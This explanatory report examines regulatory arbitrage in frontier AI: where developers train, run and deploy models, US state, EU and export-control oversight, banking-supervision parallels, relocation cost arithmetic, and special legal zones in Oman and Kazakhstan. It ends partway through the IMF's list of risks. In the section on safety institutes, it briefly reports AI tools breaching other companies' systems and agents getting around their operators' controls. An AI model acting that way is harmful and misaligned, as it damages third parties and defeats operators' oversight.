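# Regulatory arbitrage and information-sharing between jurisdictions in frontier AI development

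## How frontier AI development is spread across countries, and who supervises it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and each depends on people and equipment in other countries. A company may have its legal seat in one country, its chips in a second and most of its users elsewhere. AI rules differ from place to place, so a developer can choose, within limits, which rules it must obey by choosing where to locate each part of its business. Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully rearranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies, without changing the activity itself or its risks.

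A related problem is that each government authority sees only the part of a business within its jurisdiction and may lack facts that the firm or a foreign authority holds. Banking supervisors have worked on both problems since the 1970s, and people who design AI rules often borrow from them.

### One model, from data to copied weights

A developer based in San Francisco that wants to build a new model starts with data: text, code and images, much of it copied from the public internet, plus examples that people write or grade by hand. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that companies outsource much of this labelling to countries with lower wages. The labellers and the server that stores the data each have a physical location, but the data can go anywhere, because copying it from Oregon to Dublin leaves the original intact.

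A model consists largely of numbers called weights, sometimes a trillion or more in the biggest systems. During training, the computer predicts the next word of a text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. The amount of calculation is usually called "compute", which Third Way, a US think tank, compares to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Lawmakers like this measure because they can quantify it. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

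Training is the stage most tied to a physical location. It needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and developers usually keep the chips close together because communication over distance slows the work. A developer can still move its next training run to another country by booking capacity there, while its engineers direct the run from San Francisco. Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that most developers rented chips from cloud companies, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated this market outside China. A developer that rents depends on a separate company, with its own legal seat, for its hardware.

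When training ends, the company has a file of weights, and its own staff normally use the model before anyone else does. They test it, write code with it and may use it to help develop its successor. This internal use is the easiest stage to relocate and the hardest to see from outside. The staff can be in California while the weights are on a server in Norway, and the company can move the work by copying the file to another data centre and changing who may log in. A law that applies only from release does not cover internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. The bill therefore includes a separate requirement for large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

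After release, our San Francisco company keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send in requests and get answers back. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and it takes more computing in total than training does because so many people use the result. The company can spread this work over data centres in several countries and serve customers in Paris from Texas, but French and European rules still apply to its service there. If it dislikes those rules, it can only refuse the customers and lose the revenue. Users therefore give a government its strongest hold over a foreign developer. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that users in California, New York or Illinois are enough to bind "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world", though this is a law firm's reading of the statutes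 and not a court ruling.

Finally, a company may send a model's weights to a cloud partner abroad, publish them for anyone to download, or lose them to a thief. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have downloaded it, but whoever holds a copy still needs chips to run it. Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating compute because governments can count chips and keep them from a buyer, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share.

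Where a developer is based and where its staff work both matter at every stage. A developer can set up a foreign subsidiary with some paperwork and use it to sign contracts with chip suppliers or customers. Moving researchers is slower, because they have families and visas to consider. Researchers are also scarce, and nearby competitors would gladly hire those who refuse to move.

### Who can compel a developer, and who has to ask

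The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It pays closest attention to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and it can add models trained with less compute because of what they can do. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these enforcement powers were to begin in August 2026.

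In the United States, laws aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models come from the states. California enacted the first in September 2025. New York followed with its RAISE Act, which its legislature later amended to bring it closer to California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois became the third when its governor signed a similar act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In each state, an agency receives reports and the attorney general can go to court. The comparison below draws on the text of California's law, on Morrison Foerster and, for Illinois, on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

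| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
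| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The deadline in all three states drops to 24 hours when people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The agency New York chose also supervises banks and insurers, and its new AI office can write further rules.

These are powers to obtain documents and to punish silence or false statements. None of the three acts requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model. The penalties are also small. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for whom a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably encourage compliance more than the fine does.

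The federal government has also actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A December 2025 executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. As of late November 2026, however, the main federal attempts to override these laws were still executive actions, not statutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading bill in Congress was then being revised to let stricter state laws stand.

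The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls. It can refuse a licence to sell advanced chips abroad, and it can place a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to that company. On 23 November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, and six other Southeast Asian firms to the list (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). BIS can compel companies to comply, but its export controls govern who gets the hardware and do not cover whether a developer has tested its model properly.

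Safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, often before release, mostly depend on developers' consent. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. In August 2026 the White House settled the details of federal tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Even then the tests were voluntary, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. In October CAISSI and two security agencies published ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*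 notes that the agencies ask companies to voluntarily share information on such incidents and on near-misses.

Developers' consent to share information depends on trust, and they will want to know who else reads what they hand over. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline mentioned concerns about the center's independence.

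### What bank supervisors do

A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposed that governments regulate the large companies behind frontier models instead of the individual models, and noted that the United States already regulates finance and insurance this way. This kind of regulation is most developed in banking.

Governments supervise banks because banks promise depositors their money on demand but lend most of it out for years. If depositors lose confidence, they all try to withdraw their money at once, and even a sound bank cannot turn its loans into cash that quickly. The losses then spread to banks that lent to it, and often to taxpayers, who guarantee the deposits. Ordinary customers cannot inspect a bank's loans, so a public authority does it for them.

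Capital requirements set the minimum capital a bank must have to absorb losses before they reach its depositors. Capital is money that the owners have put into the bank or left there as profit, and the bank does not have to repay it. A bank might finance $100 million of loans with $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If $5 million of the loans go bad, the owners bear the loss and every depositor still gets paid. If $10 million go bad, the remaining $90 million no longer covers the deposits. The international minimum is 8 per cent of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted for its risk, plus further buffers. It comes from the Basel accords, which central bankers and supervisors negotiate and each country then writes into its own law. Less capital means a higher return on each dollar the owners put in, as long as nothing goes wrong, so banks have a standing reason to look for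 places with lower requirements.

When a bank operates abroad, two authorities supervise it. The home supervisor, in the country where the bank has its head office, oversees the whole group worldwide. The host supervisor oversees the bank's activities in the host country, and how much it can demand depends on their legal form. A subsidiary is a separate company under the host country's law, with its own capital, and the host supervises it much like a local bank. A branch is only an office of the foreign bank, so the host can check its conduct and liquidity but relies largely on the home supervisor to judge whether the bank as a whole is sound. Frontier AI has no agreed division like this, and no authority is responsible for overseeing a developer's entire worldwide business.

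### Escaping a rule and not knowing the facts

Moving to escape a rule and withholding information from a regulator can each happen without the other, but they are easy to confuse because a firm that goes abroad often becomes harder to watch.

In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warned that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might move their work to a laxer one, but he named no developer that had done so. Access to chips is a firmer example. From October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations, but Chinese developers could still rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a proposal to close this loophole. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department did not issue an interim rule against it until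 16 November 2026. Officials may have missed individual rentals, but they knew about the route for more than two years without closing it.

A government can lack information about frontier AI development even within its own borders. Until late 2023, according to Sastry and colleagues, only the companies knew the details of their frontier training runs, and the US government typically learned of a new model when its developer announced it publicly. American firms were training these models at home and had not moved anything to avoid a rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required them to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The summaries that California requires, and that New York will require from 2027, contain some of the same information, but developers send them to state offices rather than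 the federal government.

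## What regulatory arbitrage is and when it pays

Regulatory arbitrage takes advantage of cost differences that come from differences in law. Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, explains it using the example of a trader who buys oil where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive, making a profit if the price gap is bigger than the cost of shipping. Similarly, a bank can record a swap, a contract to exchange future payments, at its New York office or its Dubai office, and the investor on the other side gets the same contract. The bank has a reason to use Dubai if the rules there cost less to follow and seem likely to stay that way long enough for the savings to cover the legal fees.

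Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) defines the practice as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment. The parties restructure the deal to reduce their regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". The word "unduly" allows for small changes, so a developer might pay a little more for electricity abroad and still be engaged in arbitrage. The definition sets no threshold for how much can change.

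Riles distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which relies on differences between the laws of two places, from categorical arbitrage, which relies on the law treating two similar things differently. Her example is an offshore company that offers American investors the same services as an investment bank. It escapes international capital rules both because it is offshore and because it does not meet the definition of a bank. A frontier developer could train its model abroad. It could also stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold in California, New York and Illinois, and have a model nearly as capable as one that crosses it. The second method is less reliable in the EU, where the AI Office can extend the rules to models below the EU's threshold.

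Arbitrage does harm when an activity affects people in one country but their regulators cannot reach it. Traders at the London office of a subsidiary brought American International Group, a US insurer, close to failure in 2008. Riles notes that their trading was largely beyond the reach of US regulators and the rescue exposed American taxpayers to $182 billion.

### Evasion, cheap power and two harder cases

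A developer that hides or lies about a training run it must report is breaking the law. This is evasion, whereas arbitrage is usually considered legal. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, objects to scholars calling arbitrage "perfectly legal" and says they should ask, among other things, whether the people who arranged a transaction reasonably believed it should receive the lighter treatment. By that standard, a scheme that a company's own lawyers doubt is closer to evasion than one a regulator has approved.

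Moving for cheap power or skilled staff is also distinct from regulatory arbitrage. A developer that builds in Norway for the hydropower would do so even if Norwegian and American law were identical. Arbitrage also differs from governments loosening their rules to compete for companies, though it is one way firms may respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold examine this competition in *AI regulation* (2025) and interpret President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI as a signal that could invite companies to shift operations to the United States.

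The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to classify. xAI built data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, faster than the local grid could supply them, and ran gas turbines to make up the shortfall. County officials at first let it run turbines without air permits, then granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. To power its second Memphis site, xAI installed more turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argues that the federal Clean Air Act required permits all along, and sued in 2026.

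The activity itself hardly changed, since the turbines supply the same computers and pollute much the same air from either side of the state line. It is less clear whether xAI crossed the line because of the rules. The Southaven site was a former power plant, which is a convenient place to generate electricity, and officials in Memphis had been lenient too. If the NAACP is right about federal law, running the turbines without permits was unlawful in both states, so the move was not arbitrage in the usual sense.

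A start-up with Chinese founders built Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as online research with little supervision. In 2025 the company raised money from the American investor Benchmark, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and laid off many of its employees in China. US rules in force since January 2025 restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies, so a base in Singapore made it easier to raise money and to find an American buyer. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company. China's commerce ministry then opened a review, and in April 2026 the country's main planning agency blocked the purchase and told the parties to unwind it.

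Manus moved staff and gave up much of its Chinese business. It would be misleading to call this pure arbitrage, because the company's economics changed along with its legal position.

Chinese officials could still stop the sale after the company moved its headquarters out of China. Any firm planning such a move has to account for that risk.

### The sum a developer has to do

Moving pays when the saving in compliance costs, delay and liability is greater than the total of three costs:

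saving > cost of moving + profit from lost markets + (chance that the old rule follows × cost if it does)

Not all the limits on regulatory arbitrage are financial. Fleischer listed legal limits, transaction costs, and professional, ethical and political constraints. In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Elizabeth Pollman adds that companies need public acceptance and that a place's laws come bundled with its resources. A developer cannot choose another country's law and keep all the benefits of being in San Francisco.

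A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue and keeps $4 billion after running costs. A quarter of that $4 billion comes from customers in the jurisdiction whose rules it dislikes. The figures below are assumptions, except for the legal penalties and the length of the delay.

Suppose a duty to report incidents and summarise risks requires 50 staff at $400,000 each and $5 million for lawyers and auditors, for a total of $25 million a year. Moving 300 researchers at $500,000 each would cost $150 million, so the move would take six years to pay for itself even if the duty applied only to companies based in the jurisdiction the developer left. If the duty applies to anyone with local users, as Crowell & Moring read the American state laws, escaping it would also mean giving up those customers, who in this example bring in $1 billion a year. Even ignoring the law would be cheaper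 than leaving, since 20 violations a year at California's maximum of $1 million each would cost $20 million, which is less than the cost of compliance.

A rule that delays a training run is much more expensive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back the release of its ERNIE Bot chatbot for roughly six months during a mandatory security assessment. If a government delayed a training run for that long, and the new model would have earned an extra $3 billion a year after running costs, the delay would cost $1.5 billion.

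If the rule applies only to training inside the country, the developer can rent computing capacity abroad without moving its researchers or losing its customers. Suppose this costs an extra $200 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that the government extends the rule to the foreign run, in which case the developer suffers the delay anyway and pays a fine. At the EU AI Act's maximum rate of 3 per cent of turnover, the fine would be $300 million. The delay and fine would together cost $1.8 billion, so the expected cost of the government extending the rule is a fifth of that, or $360 million.

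| | Reporting duty | Six-month delay to training |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from leaving | $25 million a year | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of moving | $150 million | $200 million |
| Profit from lost markets | $1 billion a year if the duty covers local users | None if the rule covers only local training |
| Expected cost of the rule following | Not needed for the result | $360 million |
| Cheaper choice | Stay and comply | Train abroad |

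The developer would train at home only if it thought the chance of the rule following it abroad was above about 72 per cent. At the original one-in-five chance, it would still train abroad even if the new model earned half as much. A permanent ban would cost it $3 billion a year, enough to justify moving the whole laboratory if that would avoid the ban. The example leaves out liability because it depends heavily on which country's law a court applies, and courts often decide that by where the harm happened.

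The result changes if the six-month delay applies to sales to local users. Training abroad would not avoid the delay, but the developer would not need to leave. It could launch on time everywhere else and delay only the local launch, at a cost of $375 million, a quarter of the $1.5 billion.

### What banks did when rules differed

Regulatory arbitrage can be studied in banking because supervisors' rules and banks' foreign lending are both on record. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2011) examines the claims, such as loans and securities, that banks from 26 countries held on 120 others between 1996 and 2007. It measures the yearly percentage change in claims for each pair of countries. Its data on the rules come from three worldwide surveys of bank regulators, with more than 300 questions on matters such as capital and permitted bank activities.

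Houston and colleagues found that bank money tended to flow from countries with stricter rules to countries with lighter ones. In separate data on 301 large banks, those based in stricter countries were more likely to open a branch or subsidiary where regulation was lighter. Governments may change their rules in response to these flows, which would reverse cause and effect. To reduce this problem, the researchers controlled for growth opportunities and fixed differences between countries, and tested whether changes in rules were associated with changes in flows. Their main findings held, though they acknowledge that such problems are hard to eliminate.

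The link was much stronger when the receiving country had an advanced economy and strong rights for owners and creditors. Light regulation was not enough by itself. The study measured where banks sent money and opened offices, not where they kept their headquarters. In AI, those activities are closer to training a model abroad than to moving a company's researchers.

Bank takeovers show a similar pattern. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 7,297 domestic and 916 cross-border deals announced between 1995 and 2012. In the cross-border deals, the buyer's country tended to have stronger regulation than the target bank's country.

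*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) examines what happened within Britain when only some lenders faced tighter rules. The Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank it regulated, ranging from 8 to 23 per cent, based on the bank's organisation, systems and reporting procedures. The economists could therefore treat changes in the ratios as largely independent of a bank's lending plans, which made the effect of those changes easier to identify.

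The requirements covered British-owned banks and British subsidiaries of foreign banks. Branches of foreign banks, which made up 173 of the 277 banks in the sample, followed their home countries' capital rules, which typically set a flat 8 per cent. When requirements rose, the banks they covered cut lending, while the foreign branches increased theirs enough to offset about a third of the cut.

Competitors already in Britain took some of the business, so a rule can lose part of its effect without any bank moving or anyone restructuring to avoid it. A rule on frontier AI could lose more of its effect this way than the rule on bank lending did, because lenders rely on local knowledge of borrowers, while many software customers can switch models quickly. But a rule that covers every developer serving local users would close this particular gap.

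### Targets that cannot leave

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that a government's rules are more likely to spread abroad when they regulate "inelastic" targets, which cannot easily move. Her main example is consumers. A company that wants European customers has to sell to them where they live, whereas capital can move to a country with lighter rules.

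By this test, rules on sales to users should be harder to avoid than rules on training runs, with rules on data centres in between. Owners cannot move an existing data centre to another country, but they can build the next one there, so a strict rule may work well for a few years and then become less effective as the equipment ages.

Lancieri and colleagues describe what follows as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply with the rule or avoid it. If companies avoid it, the government can tolerate this or step up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad, and a company can respond by leaving the market. Companies are more likely to comply when avoidance costs more than compliance or when they expect the government to escalate. The probability in the calculation above is how likely they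 think escalation is, and a government can raise it by showing early that it will pursue firms that move.

If many governments pursue every firm abroad, developers face conflicting demands and may have to build separate products for different markets. Lancieri and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. They expect countries to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where this brings clear economic benefits. They also warn that companies can play governments against each other to obtain weaker rules.

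Companies can influence regulation by threatening to move abroad, even if they never do. Riles quotes the legal scholar John Coffee, who describes how American banks argued that tighter regulation would force them to move business abroad. In Coffee's account, differences between countries' rules gave the industry a powerful argument for keeping derivatives deregulated.

### Do AI rules drive developers away?

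AI companies make similar arguments. According to Abiri, OpenAI told the US government in March 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would push AI development towards places with minimal oversight. The next month it told the British government that investment and talent would go to countries whose rules encourage AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

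The belief behind these warnings is that removing safety rules would speed up development enough to matter in a race between countries. Abiri calls this the "low drag" assumption and counters that China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023 without halting their release. Eleven companies had reportedly received approval by early September that year, less than a month after the rules took effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri also cites Bradford's argument that Europe trails the United States in technology mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

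Some of Abiri's other evidence is less convincing. IBM reported that common data standards cut its processing time for outside data by 58 per cent, but it was assessing its own programme. Abiri also draws on Britain's regulatory sandbox, which lets selected financial firms test products under supervision. Firms in it raised about 15 per cent more funding, but the scheme helps firms through regulation, so it is weak evidence about a rule that stops a training run. Baidu's six-month wait shows that some approval rules cause serious delay.

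Abiri also argues that technological leads in AI are too brief to justify giving up safety rules. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular public ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Such short leads may be a good reason for a government not to sacrifice safety for speed, but they give a company more reason to fear a six-month delay, since a rival could overtake it in that time.

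Surveys of founders' intentions do not settle whether regulation drives companies abroad. In one by Tech Nation, a British start-up network, 43 per cent of UK founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But the submission to Parliament that included this figure also stressed shortages of investment and specialist staff, and founders who consider moving may not do so.

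Companies have more often kept a product out of a market than moved a laboratory. Lancieri and colleagues cite Google's withdrawal from China over censorship, and decisions by Meta and Apple to delay or avoid launching AI models in Europe. Manus did relocate, but access to American money was a large part of the reason. There is no well-documented case of a leading developer moving its main laboratory abroad to escape an AI safety law. But American state AI safety laws mostly require reports and disclosures, so the lack of such a case is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a ban or a long delay.

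### When competition between rules helps

The possibility that firms will leave can also discourage governments from imposing costly rules that bring little benefit. Riles gives the example of national accounting practices that differ out of historical habit and make it harder to connect markets. Traders who find a way around these differences may make markets more stable without undermining any policy that voters care about. Karolyi likewise concluded from the research on bank takeovers that not all regulatory arbitrage is cause for concern.

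Different rules also let governments learn from each other. Britain introduced its financial sandbox in 2015, and Abiri reports that the model has spread to more than 50 countries. Only Illinois will require yearly audits, which should let legislators elsewhere see whether auditors find problems that companies' own reports miss.

This kind of competition works best when the people who choose a lighter rule also bear its risks. A country that accepts looser accounting standards may mostly hurt its own investors. But if a developer trains a dangerous model under lax rules, the damage could reach people in countries that had no say in those rules and gained nothing from the investment they attracted.

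## Special legal zones and the domestic law around them

A special legal zone is a defined area where a government replaces part of its ordinary law and leaves the rest in force. A developer that moves to one is therefore not subject to all of the country's ordinary law, as it normally would be after moving abroad. Some zones change little beyond taxes, customs duties and permits. Others are separate jurisdictions with their own civil and commercial law, regulator and courts. Governments market both kinds to foreign companies in similar terms, so a developer can't reliably tell from a zone's name which laws apply there.

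Four questions are enough to classify any zone:

1. Who makes its law?
2. Who supervises its firms?
3. Whose courts decide disputes?
4. What may its firms sell to residents of the country outside it?

The source of a zone's law determines whether a new national AI act would automatically apply to developers there. The supervisor could demand records of a training run, and the courts matter to anyone seeking compensation for harm. For the host country, the most important question is whether firms in the zone can sell to its residents. If they can serve the whole population, lighter rules in the zone undercut the domestic ones. If they can serve only foreigners, the host gets the investment while most of the risk falls on people elsewhere.

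### Oman's two zones

Oman created one zone of each kind within four months, both in Muscat. Sultan Haitham bin Tarik founded the International Financial Centre of Oman on 12 January 2026 by Royal Decree 8/2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Special Zone on 30 April by Royal Decree 50/2026, which the Omani law website Decree (2026) publishes in English. The AI zone falls under a general law on economic zones, *Royal Decree 38/2025* (2025), available from the Public Authority for Special Economic Zones and Free Zones (OPAZ). The financial centre has its own law, which *Oman's New Financial Frontier* (Al Tamimi & Company, 2026) summarises.

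| | Artificial Intelligence Special Zone | International Financial Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the law | Oman's ordinary lawmakers, with listed exceptions | The Sultan and the centre's board; some Omani laws still apply |
| Who supervises firms | OPAZ for licences and records, ordinary Omani authorities for the rest | The centre's own regulator for financial and related services |
| Whose courts decide | Omani courts | The centre's own courts in civil, commercial and labour cases |
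| Sales to residents outside | Under ordinary Omani law | Under Omani law, except for marketing, offers and related advice |

The AI zone's benefits are mostly financial and administrative. Foreigners may own a company outright. Companies pay no income tax for ten years, and the exemption can be renewed twice for some activities. They also pay no customs duty on equipment needed to build or run their projects, which should include servers and chips. OPAZ has five working days to decide on a foreign worker's permit, and if it misses the deadline, the worker gets the permit. These benefits reduce the cost of moving to the zone, but they don't exempt a developer from any AI safety rules.

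Article 2 of the zones law keeps all other Omani law in force unless the zones law or the zone's founding decree makes an exception. The founding decree grants only the benefits already in the general law. The Council of Ministers can give a strategic project further "advantages, incentives, and facilities" that no existing law contains. The English text of the article granting this power omits the word "exemptions", which appears in similar lists elsewhere in the law, so it is doubtful that ministers could use the power to waive a safety rule.

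Ordinary labour law may deter an AI laboratory more than the tax holiday attracts it. Decree's *The Artificial Intelligence Special Zone in Muscat* (2026) notes that Oman reserves some jobs for its citizens and that companies in the zone may not hire foreign software engineers. A company that wants to bring 300 researchers from San Francisco gains little from a fast permit if the law bars foreigners from their occupation.

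Decree's article is also too broad in describing the financial centre as a place where Omani law does not apply. According to Al Tamimi & Company, Oman's laws on crime, tax, money laundering, cybercrime, national security and emergencies still apply there. Most other Omani legislation does not, unless a specific law or royal decree extends it to the centre. A new Omani law on frontier AI would apply automatically in the AI zone, but would apply in the financial centre only if a specific law or royal decree extended it there.

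The centre's courts also retain ties to the state, despite the phrase "separate jurisdiction". Trowers & Hamlins, another law firm, notes that they issue judgments in the Sultan's name and that they and Oman's national courts enforce each other's decisions. The firm also points to Article 8, which legally treats some promotional activity outside the centre as having happened inside it. For example, a bank could make an offer to a customer elsewhere in Muscat, and the centre's law would govern the resulting contract.

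An AI developer would gain little from the centre at present. The centre licenses financial services and businesses that support them, including technology suppliers. A developer might register a holding company there, but EY's *Oman establishes International Financial Centre* (2026) notes that licensed firms that open branches or invest outside the centre are subject to local laws wherever they do so. A data centre elsewhere in Oman would therefore come under Omani law. In February 2026 the centre had not yet issued its own rules and regulations, so nobody could compare them with the Omani law they would replace.

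Saudi Arabia's Cloud Computing and Information Technology zone falls between Oman's two zones. Since April 2026, companies licensed there have been exempt from the kingdom's ordinary laws on companies, commercial registration and trade names. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia Approves Governance Regulations For Four Special Economic Zones* cautions that this does not place them outside Saudi law altogether. The national communications regulator runs the zone day to day, according to EnterpriseAM's *Codified rules for industrial and digital economic zones*. A government can thus replace one branch of law in a zone and keep the others, so a company told that a zone has "its own framework" needs to check which branch of law the framework replaces.

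### How the Astana centre is built

Kazakhstan's Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC) opened in 2018. The IMF's *The Astana International Financial Center and the Kazakhstan Financial System* (2024) uses evidence from mid-2023 to examine how this separate jurisdiction fits with the country around it. Kazakhstan copied the design from Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Qatar. It amended its constitution to allow a special legal regime for finance in Astana, and placed the centre on the city's Expo 2017 site. Participants must have a physical presence there.

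The centre's law follows the common law of England and Wales, in which judges develop much of commercial law by following earlier decisions. International banks and investors know this system and often write their contracts under it. A Management Council, chaired by Kazakhstan's president and including several senior domestic officials, sets the centre's strategy and can adopt its laws. The Astana Financial Services Authority (AFSA) licenses and supervises financial firms. It also drafts the regulations, which take effect when the AIFC's governor signs them. AFSA's board approves the more detailed rules.

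The court of the Astana International Financial Centre (AIFC) hears commercial disputes, and its judges are foreigners with experience in England and Wales. Kazakhstan keeps jurisdiction over criminal and administrative proceedings in the centre, and its anti-money-laundering law applies there.

By June 2023 the court and the centre's arbitration body had completed 2,174 cases, of which 1,695 ended in mediated settlements and only 64 in court judgments. In almost 98 per cent of the cases, parties with business in Kazakhstan had chosen to bring the dispute to the AIFC, and Kazakh law governed nearly all of these. Companies were using the centre's judges and mediators without adopting its law. A separate court is therefore weak evidence that a zone lets firms escape domestic rules.

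### What the Astana centre may sell to Kazakhstan

The boundary with the domestic market rests on currency regulations that AFSA, the central bank and the domestic financial regulator agreed in 2021. They exist because a bank inside the centre could otherwise help Kazakh residents get around the country's controls on capital and its monetary policy. Banks in the AIFC may generally work only in foreign currency. The IMF's list of what participants could offer to residents outside the centre, as of May 2023, is in simplified form:

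| Service | What the regulations allow |
|---|---|
| Deposits | Not for ordinary residents, with some exceptions for Islamic banks |
| Loans | To companies, in foreign currency |
| Islamic banking | In any currency |
| Insurance | Reinsurance and specialist cover such as cyber risk, but not ordinary motor, property or life insurance |
| Investment services | In any currency |
| Activities that AFSA does not regulate | In national currency, with payment through a Kazakh bank |

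The last row is the most relevant to AI. About 85 per cent of the centre's participants were non-financial firms, such as IT services, data processing and hosting companies. They must register with AFSA but do not need a financial licence, and they may sell to residents as long as a domestic bank handles the payment. The centre's boundary was designed to control money and does little to stop software from crossing it. An AI company could therefore register in the centre, sign contracts under common law and serve customers all over Kazakhstan. It would not get the centre's tax exemptions, which apply only to financial activities. The state keeps jurisdiction over administrative proceedings, so any domestic AI rule that officials enforce through administrative penalties would probably still apply to the company.

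The centre was small when the IMF examined it. At the end of March 2023, its financial assets were $1.35 billion, or 0.6 per cent of Kazakhstan's GDP, while those of the country's financial system were slightly more than 60 per cent. It had about 1,900 registered firms at the end of May, but AFSA had licensed only 74 of them for financial activities, and 47 of these were Kazakh. When the state oil and gas company KazMunayGaz sold shares on both of the country's exchanges in 2022, the AIFC's exchange raised $35 million of the $327 million total.

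The high share of local firms matters because the government set up the centre to attract foreign business. A Kazakh company can use corporate forms there that domestic law does not offer, and moving between the two legal systems, which share a city, costs almost nothing. This need not be arbitrage, since a company may want a more flexible shareholder agreement and accept every safeguard that goes with it. But a firm that does want a lighter rule can move just as cheaply, whereas a laboratory pays a lot to relocate its researchers abroad.

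### Four risks, and one regulator for each activity

The IMF identified four risks when a country has two regimes for the same kind of business. The first is that information fragments, because each authority sees only the firms it supervises. In a pilot scheme for crypto-assets, five exchanges under AFSA worked with eight banks under the domestic regulator. A customer's money could pass through both systems in a single transaction, so neither regulator could follow it alone. The authorities had signed an agreement in 2020 to exchange information, but they had no group that met regularly to discuss risks across the two systems.

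A second risk is that, where responsibilities are unclear, neither regulator covers an activity or both write rules for it. The IMF's clearest example of duplication is Islamic banking, which avoids charging interest. Kazakhstan had four Islamic banks in 2023, which together held well under 1 per cent of the country's financial assets. The domestic regulator licensed and supervised two of them, and AFSA the other two. The IMF said this arrangement was "quite hard to justify" as a permanent one.

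Third, the authorities may have conflicting goals. AFSA's objectives include keeping the centre's financial system safe and fostering financial technology, and the centre's founding statute strongly emphasises attracting investment. A regulator in this position may lower its standards to win business from the other regime. AFSA also registers new firms, through a separate unit, whereas Dubai assigns registration to a different body to avoid the conflict.

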